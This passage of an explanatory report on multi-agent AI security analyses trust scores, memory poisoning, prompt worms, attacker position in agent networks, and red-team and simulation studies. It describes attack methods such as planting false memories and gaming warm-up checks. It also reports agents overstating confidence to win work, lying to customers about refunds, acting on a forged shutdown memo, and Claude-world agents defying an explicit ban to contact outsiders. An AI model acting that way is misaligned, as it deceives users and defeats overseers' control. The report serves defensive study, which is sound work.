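A marketplace could accept reports only from parties with a receipt for the transaction. This would stop a fraudster from inventing customers for free, but the fraudster could still trade with itself and pay the marketplace's fees.

Simple ratings would leave no room for planted instructions, but they would carry less information than written reports. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant. Even with that agreement, several models cooperated less than they did with written gossip. Zhu and colleagues also warn that, without ways to verify reports, such systems could enable defamation and unfairly exclude honest participants.

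### Tampering with the stored record

An attacker may also be able to change the agent's memory of past dealings. For example, a sender with eight good outcomes and two bad ones has a trust score of 0.75. Deleting one bad outcome raises the score to 9/11, or 0.82, and the agent will pay in advance again. The attacker could also add two bad outcomes to an honest rival's perfect record of eight good ones, which would lower the rival's score from 0.90 to 0.75.

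If the agent keeps its memories as written notes, the attacker may be able to plant a false one without access to the database, by sending a message that the agent summarises and saves, such as "this supplier has completed twelve orders without a problem". When the agent later searches its memory for that supplier, it finds the note and may treat it as its own experience. Researchers have planted false memories both by altering the stored data directly and through ordinary conversations with the agent.

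Such an attack can last much longer than a single prompt injection. The false note can influence every later decision about the supplier, long after the original message has left the conversation. Someone inspecting the current messages would find nothing suspicious. If the agent writes new summaries based on the note, deleting the note may not remove the claim.

A safer system would let only ordinary software change the counts of good and bad outcomes, and only after confirming a payment or an inspection. The agent could still write notes, but each would have to state who made the claim, so that a supplier's description of itself would not be mistaken for an established fact. This makes the record harder to corrupt, but it also captures less. If a supplier gave evasive answers but its pumps passed inspection, the software would record only a good outcome.

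The developer could also keep old copies of the memory and restore one after an attack. But if the attack went unnoticed for a month, restoring the last clean copy would also erase a month of genuine experience.

### Overstating confidence to win work

A sender can also exploit the agent's uncertainty about why something went wrong. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to do it. The AI agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails, and the user sees the result only if she hires it. She doesn't know how capable the AI agent is, or whether it reports honestly or says whatever earns it the most.

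Write *r* for the value of success, *e* for the cost of doing the task herself and *c* for the fee. She should hire the AI agent if its chance of success ρ satisfies

*r*ρ − *c* > *r* − *e*

ρ > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*

If success is worth $100, her own effort costs $60 and the fee is $20, the AI agent needs a chance of success above 0.6.

Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-period game. If the user believed that every high-confidence report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the AI agent could exaggerate without penalty.

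A good reputation can offer similar protection. In a simplified example, half of an AI agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it succeeds at 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. An honest agent reports high confidence only on easy tasks, while a dishonest one reports it on every task.

| User's belief that the AI agent is honest | Chance of success after a "high" report | Belief in honesty if the task fails | Chance of success after the next "high" report |
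|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.6, both users hire the AI agent the first time. After a failure, only the more trusting user would hire it again. A dishonest AI agent with the better reputation can therefore exaggerate once without losing its next job.

#### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the AI agent and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, partly because it predicted that the user would accept a high report only about 68 percent of the time, although she would always have accepted one. A model that predicted the user's behavior more accurately would have had reason to exaggerate more.

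The model also exaggerated on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own accuracy. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when it was asked directly and by 19 points in the game. When it gave an answer with at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent of the time inside it. An agent that relied on the 87 percent figure would trust the model's confident answers too much once the model had something to gain from them.

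Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68 percent of the benefit because of the exaggeration. A user who knew exactly how the model reported would avoid only 29 percent of that loss. The rest was unavoidable because the model reported high confidence on both easy and hard tasks, so the user could not tell them apart. These figures come from one model and a two-period game, but they show why a user may need another source of information about the task as well as better-calibrated trust.

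A different contract could make the reports more informative. Suppose an AI agent earns $1,000 if it succeeds and pays a $4,000 penalty if it fails. If it cares only about this payment, it gains from taking the job when

ρ × $1,000 > (1 − ρ) × $4,000

so it should claim high confidence only when ρ is above 0.8. This is the threshold rule again, with the sender now bearing the loss. An honest AI agent would probably charge more in return for taking this risk, and the two sides would need to agree on what counts as failure.

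### Lies told to a trusting customer

A good record can also make an agent check less. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied customer-service agents that had a reason to deny customers something they were owed. In one case, a customer was entitled to a refund to their card, but the company preferred to keep the money. The researchers asked the model before each conversation what the customer was owed, and scored only cases where it answered correctly, so that they were less likely to mistake ignorance for lying.

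In the main version, where nobody told the models to lie, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in more than half of the cases. A further comparison of customers with different starting levels of trust used the 11 models that lied to the least trusting customers at least 20 percent of the time.

| Customer's initial trust | Lies that succeeded | Lies the customer detected |
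|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 72% |
| High | 58% | 32% |

The models lied in about 38 percent of cases regardless of the customer's level of trust, but higher trust roughly tripled the share of cases in which a lie succeeded, from about 7 percent to 22 percent.

The design explains the direction of this effect, because the customer was another language model instructed to check claims less often when it trusted the agent more. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how harmful such a policy can be than of how real customers behave. The steady rate of lying also doesn't show that senders ignore how much others trust them, because the researchers never directly showed the models the customer's level of trust. In *The Confidence Game*, the model had access to the user's beliefs about it, and it exaggerated somewhat more when the user thought it was more honest or more capable.

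A purchasing agent can avoid this weakness by inspecting some tips at random, however good the sender's record is. If an inspection costs $1,500 and the agent inspects one tip in five, it spends an average of $300 per tip. Even if inspections never failed, the agent would miss a single bad tip four times in five. But the sender couldn't tell which tips the agent would inspect, and couldn't lower its chance of being caught by building a better record.

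## How misplaced trust spreads among agents

A sender that deceives one agent can, through it, mislead agents the sender has never contacted. Suppose a stranger tells the manufacturer's purchasing agent that a new pump supplier is reliable. The purchasing agent gives this claim a trust of 0.6 and repeats it, without checking, to the accounting agent, which controls payments. The accounting agent has a long, good record with the purchasing agent and gives its messages a trust of 0.95. If the accounting agent takes the message for its colleague's own finding, it will trust the supplier at 0.95 and pay in advance, which requires a trust of 0.8. If it knows that its colleague passed on a stranger's claim, it has no reason to trust the supplier above 0.6 and should decline to pay in advance.

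The purchasing agent earned its good record through its own work, so the accounting agent can't use that record to judge the stranger. A request likewise gains trust from the agent that passes it on, which is how attacks that move between agent protocols get past agents that rank roles correctly.

A deceived agent can also store the claim in memory that other agents read. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence against this, explains that a poisoned memory may at first look like a harmless preference or a note about a task. It becomes dangerous when an agent retrieves it while reasoning, when the system promotes it to shared memory, or when another agent reuses it. The harm can come long after the attack, as with a false note in a single agent's memory, but it can also reach an agent that never saw the original message.

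Getting false material into an agent's memory seems to be easy. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gave agents memories of an ordinary five-day working week, then sent them malicious content by email or calendar invitation in 16 scenarios. The agents, which had no active defence, stored the content in 98 percent of cases on average, and it later took effect in about 60 percent. The test did not examine whether the content spread from one agent to another. One memory design, ExpeL, made agents less likely to use the poisoned memories because it presents memories as examples of earlier attempts, not as authoritative facts.

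MAPLE-Guard keeps a hidden record for each memory, including its origin, who may read it and how its earlier uses turned out. The manufacturer's software could use such a record to keep a stranger's claim about a supplier out of the memory that the accounting agent reads. Cleaning up after an attack is difficult without one. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that undoing an attack is much harder in a system with shared memory than in a single agent. For example, deleting the stranger's message from the purchasing agent's memory would not remove the accounting agent's copy.

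### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people in a group revise their opinions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use it to study how far one attacker can move a group of AI agents. In each round, an agent combines its starting belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it hears from:

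*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *γs*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*)*αb*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *b*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s belief in round *t*, and *s*ᵢ is the belief it started with. Its stubbornness *γ* is the weight it always gives to that starting belief. The constant *α* controls how much of its current belief it keeps when it hears from others. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, divide the remaining influence among the other agents.

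Suppose a malicious adviser insists that the new supplier is reliable, so its belief stays at 1. The purchasing and accounting agents both start at 0. Each gives a weight of 0.2 to its starting belief and 0.8 to the other two parties, split equally, so that *γ* is 0.2 and *α* is 0. If both honest agents settle at a belief *x*, then

*x* = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5*x*)

*x* = 0.4 + 0.4*x*

*x* ≈ 0.67

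The two honest agents' belief rises to 0.40 in the first round, 0.56 in the second and 0.62 in the third, and ends at 0.67. The adviser's own messages account for 0.40 of that final value. The other 0.27 comes from the honest agents passing the adviser's influence back and forth.

Now suppose each honest agent gives the adviser only a tenth of the 0.8 and gives the rest to its colleague. Then

*x* = 0.8 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9*x*)

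*x* = 0.08 + 0.72*x*

*x* ≈ 0.29

The adviser's share of attention fell by four fifths, but its effect fell by less than three fifths, because the adviser has influenced both honest agents, and they now listen more to each other.

The weight of 0.2 on the starting belief stops the adviser from moving both honest agents all the way to 1. Without that weight, both would eventually reach 1, however small a share of attention they gave the adviser. Abedini and colleagues stress that the attacker would need neither competence nor a good reputation. It would only have to keep insisting while the others remained willing to change their beliefs. A small share would slow the process. At a tenth of the attention, the two agents would reach 0.65 after ten rounds, so a developer could limit the damage by ending the discussion early.

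Making every agent more stubborn would also limit the spread of misplaced trust, but an honest agent that keeps its starting belief resists corrections as well as lies. If that belief is wrong, the agent's stubbornness pulls the whole group towards the same mistake.

### The attacker's position

An attacker's influence also depends on which agents it can reach. In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't communicate directly with each other. Many systems have this shape because a coordinating agent hands out tasks and collects results. In a fully connected network, every agent exchanges messages with every other.

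Abedini and colleagues tested both shapes on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions that required common sense and 100 about which software tool suited a task, then exchanged messages for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. An attack succeeded on an honest agent if that agent's answer went from right to wrong on a question that all the honest agents got right without an attacker present.

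The table compares their results for groups of six with the model's predictions. The predictions use the same weights as the pump example, with each agent paying equal attention to everyone it hears from.

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' average belief in the example | Attack success in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.80 | 65% |
| Fully connected network | 0.44 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.28 | 24% |

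The two columns measure different things, so only the order can be compared. Both columns have the same order, and Abedini and colleagues found it across the model families they tested.

Adding honest agents to a fully connected network reduces an attacker's influence. With the same weights, ten honest agents would settle at 0.29 and a hundred at about 0.04. An attacker at the centre of a star network would still bring the others to 0.80, however many there were, because they hear only from the attacker. In the tests, enlarging the group from four to eight agents generally reduced attack success but did not fully offset the advantage of a central position. A company with a limited security budget should therefore protect its coordinating agent first.

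Abedini and colleagues also checked whether the equation describes how the agents' beliefs change. The agents wrote ordinary messages and reported how probable they thought each answer was, without using the equation. The researchers then fitted the equation to these reports. It accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in them, depending on the model and the questions.

When the researchers fitted the theory only to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent of the variation in rounds eight to ten. This is a fairly easy test, because the agents' beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, and a forecast of no change after the seventh would probably have done well too. The order of the three positions is better evidence for the theory, since it predicts what happens when someone rearranges the group.

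### Trust scores as a defence

The pump example suggests giving a suspected attacker less attention, but someone has to decide which agent to suspect. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner test the agents on questions with known answers. The owner then attached a trust score to each agent's messages, and the receiving agents had instructions to treat this score as the main factor in their decision.

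In the warm-up version, the owner set each agent's score from its accuracy on ten questions at the start and never changed it. The score was the square of the accuracy, so 80 percent accuracy gave a score of 0.64. In the random version, every agent started at 0.5, and the owner updated the scores on a randomly chosen fifth of the later questions. A third version combined the two. The researchers also tried a smarter attacker, which answered the warm-up questions correctly and started lying afterwards.

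| Model | No defence | Warm-up, simple attacker | Random checks, simple attacker | Warm-up, smarter attacker | Both checks, smarter attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 35% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up reduced the simple attacker's success rate against all five models. The random checks raised attack success for MiniMax-M2.5 from 10 to 16 percent, although Abedini and colleagues write that the defence helped consistently across models.

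The smarter attacker used the warm-up to get the owner to certify it as trustworthy. Without any defence, GPT-OSS-120B agents gave way to a stubborn liar only 9 percent of the time. Once the owner had certified the liar, they gave way 95 percent of the time. A score that one party assigns for everybody spreads misplaced trust more efficiently than gossip does, because a single error reaches the whole group at once.

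Adding random checks brought attack success down again, but for three of the five models it stayed higher than with no defence. This was a worst case, since the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. But the owner knew the right answers, which a purchasing agent often doesn't. The manufacturer could test advisers on the prices of pumps it has already bought, but an attacker could answer all of those questions honestly and lie only about the supplier it wants to promote. Abedini and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

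### Instructions that copy themselves

The attackers in these tests had to argue their case. A prompt worm is a planted instruction that includes a command for each agent to pass it on, so it spreads without further effort from its author.

Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new agents each deceived agent deceives. Suppose each deceived agent forwards the worm's instruction to five others, and each of these obeys with a probability of 0.3. Each deceived agent then deceives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. In a large network, the tenth generation would contain about 58 deceived agents. If a defence halves the probability to 0.15, each agent deceives only 0.75 others on average, and the worm dies out after reaching an average of four agents, including the first. A defence can therefore stop an outbreak even if it often fails to protect individual agents.

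*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) tested how malicious instructions spread through simulated groups of agents working towards a common goal. An attacker took over one agent, and the malicious instructions spread from it to several others. The researchers tried two kinds of defence: general safety instructions, and "vaccines", which were false memories of having handled malicious input safely. Both reduced the spread but tended to make the agents worse at working together, which is the "tax" in the title.

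The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often a worm would succeed now. The loss of cooperation when agents become more suspicious is more likely to persist, because an agent has to act on its colleagues' requests to be useful. If the accounting agent becomes suspicious of every unusual message, it may also refuse an honest request to pay a new supplier. Similarly, warnings against malicious advisers made agents ignore good advice too.

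### Tests on live networks

In 2026 Microsoft researchers attacked a network of agents to find its weaknesses. One risk they identified was "trust capture", in which an attacker takes over the way agents check each other's claims, so that checking reinforces falsehoods. For example, the accounting agent might ask three colleagues whether the new supplier is reliable, and all three might say yes. If all three are repeating what the purchasing agent told them, their answers are no more independent than the scripted messages in Check Point's test, and the check makes the accounting agent more confident without giving it any new information about the supplier.

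Microsoft's researchers also found that information could pass through chains of unaware agents, which made the source of an attack hard to trace from any one agent's position. The accounting agent can see that the purchasing agent recommended the supplier, but it may not be able to see what led to that recommendation.

A small fraction of the agents also showed early signs of defence, adopting security-related behaviours that limited how far attacks spread. This is plausible because an agent that refuses to forward a malicious message also protects everyone it would have sent it to. In the worm example, where each deceived agent deceives 1.5 others, the worm would start to die out once more than a third of the agents refused to pass it on. Fewer might be enough if they included the agents with the most connections.

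*Agents of Chaos* reports another test on running agents, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine with permanent storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, so strangers could write to it as easily as its owner could. The paper describes eleven cases, including agents complying with people who were not their owners and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

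The cases show that such failures can happen outside scripted simulations, with ordinary communication tools. Because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which ones to describe, we can't tell from these cases how often they happen. The set-up could still be instructive for a manufacturer, since it resembles how a small company might deploy an agent today.

### Eight simulated worlds

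In the longest of these experiments, Emergence AI, an American startup, built eight virtual worlds with ten agents in each. Seven of the worlds each used a single model and the eighth mixed several, according to Inc. Russia, a business news outlet. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), Bloomberg's report, mentions only the seven single-model worlds. The agents earned a digital currency, voted on laws, built tools and kept memories of past events. Most of the worlds ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The world run by Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day, when all ten of its agents had run out of energy.

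The researchers staged the first attack between the fourth and seventh days, in three waves:

1. An unknown sender sent the agents a link to a malicious page.
2. A similar message arrived that seemed to come from another resident.
3. A message contained the malicious instructions themselves, so the agents no longer had to open a link.

In all seven worlds that faced the attack, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some agents still kept interacting with the malicious content, and in several cases saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

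Tests of single agents also found a gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it, but memory makes the problem worse in a group that runs for days. A warning helps only if an agent sees it together with the thing it warns about. If a note lists the address as useful but the warning is in an old message, an agent that later finds only the note has no reason to be careful.

#### The false memo

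On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a memo forged to look as if it came from the world's administrator. It claimed that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. According to Inc. Russia, no agents in any of the worlds checked the claim before they began to act on it.

In the Gemini world, 78 minutes after the memo appeared, agents passed a law to preserve their heritage. Over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. Some of the DeepSeek agents did check the memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents publicly refuted the memo only after two days, by which time agents were treating it as background in other discussions.

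Correcting a false claim requires telling every agent that heard it and undoing the decisions they based on it. If the purchasing agent learns that the new supplier is a fraud, it can tell the accounting agent. But the accounting agent may already have paid, and a third agent may have cancelled the order with the regular supplier.

Agents in the Claude world also held firmly to a shared idea, although no attacker had planted it. They decided to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. The agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their standing instructions.

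#### What the simulation can support

Techno-Science describes another attack, in which the researchers made agents' private memories accessible to others. No world withstood all of the attacks. However, the researchers designed the environment to expose weaknesses and ran each world only once. In a second run, the agents in the Gemini world might have left its central bank alone. The experiment is good evidence that false claims and malicious notes can persist in a group of recent models, but it can't show how likely this is or which model is safest.

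### Risk as deployments grow

If many companies use the same model, their agents may all fall for the same message. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of believing a particular fraudulent offer, and the manufacturer has three agents vote on every new supplier. If the agents make mistakes independently, at least two of the three will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If all three run on the same model and always respond alike, they will all be wrong 10 percent of the time, so the vote adds no protection. Across a hundred companies that each rely on one agent, the average number of victims is ten either way. With independent mistakes, there would nearly always be a few victims, but if the agents always responded alike, all hundred companies would be deceived one time in ten and none the rest of the time.

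Real agents fall between these extremes. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15 to 50 percent of the attacks from a large public red-teaming contest also worked on other models. If false offers transferred at similar rates, a reviewer based on a different model would catch at least half of the offers that fooled the first agent, which would be an improvement but not an independent check.

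Mixing models may also change how the agents behave. Some agents that had committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day among copies of themselves committed almost none in Emergence AI's mixed world. Agents based on Grok still committed violent or unlawful acts more often than the others there. There was only one run of the mixed world, so something other than the mixture might have caused the drop in harmful acts.

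Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as chains of agents grow longer. The manufacturer may pay a fraudulent supplier because its accounting agent relied on a purchasing agent with a good record, which in turn relied on a stranger's message that the marketplace only delivered. If the accounting agent records the loss only against the purchasing agent, the stranger's record stays clean and the stranger can try again through someone else. The accounting agent could also record the loss against the original source, but only if each agent in the chain had passed on where the claim came from.

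Claims about how these risks would scale are mostly projections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that interacting agents with private information and competing goals can produce covert collusion, coordinated attacks and cascades of failures. It also predicts that agents will take on more national security work, including controlling drone swarms. But the groups in Abedini and colleagues' tests had at most eight agents, and Emergence AI's worlds had ten each. Nobody has measured a cascade through thousands of companies' agents. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, larger networks aren't always more dangerous, since a lone attacker loses influence as a network of equals grows but keeps it if the growing network depends on a single hub.

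The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents acting together can already do harm outside simulations. But neither the break-in nor AE Studio's swarm test establishes how likely a wider cascade is.

Delayed effects make it hard to tell whether an attack is over. Suppose the purchasing agent has stored a malicious note and has a 2 percent chance of using it in any given task. A security team that watched the next 10 tasks would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing the note take effect, so it would usually conclude that the agent was safe. Over 100 tasks, the chance rises to 87 percent. Emergence AI's researchers suggest that security tests may need to last longer, and that developers should separate agents' memories and tools more strictly. A team that searched the stored notes could find the malicious one sooner, but it would also need to search the memory of every agent that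 might have copied it.
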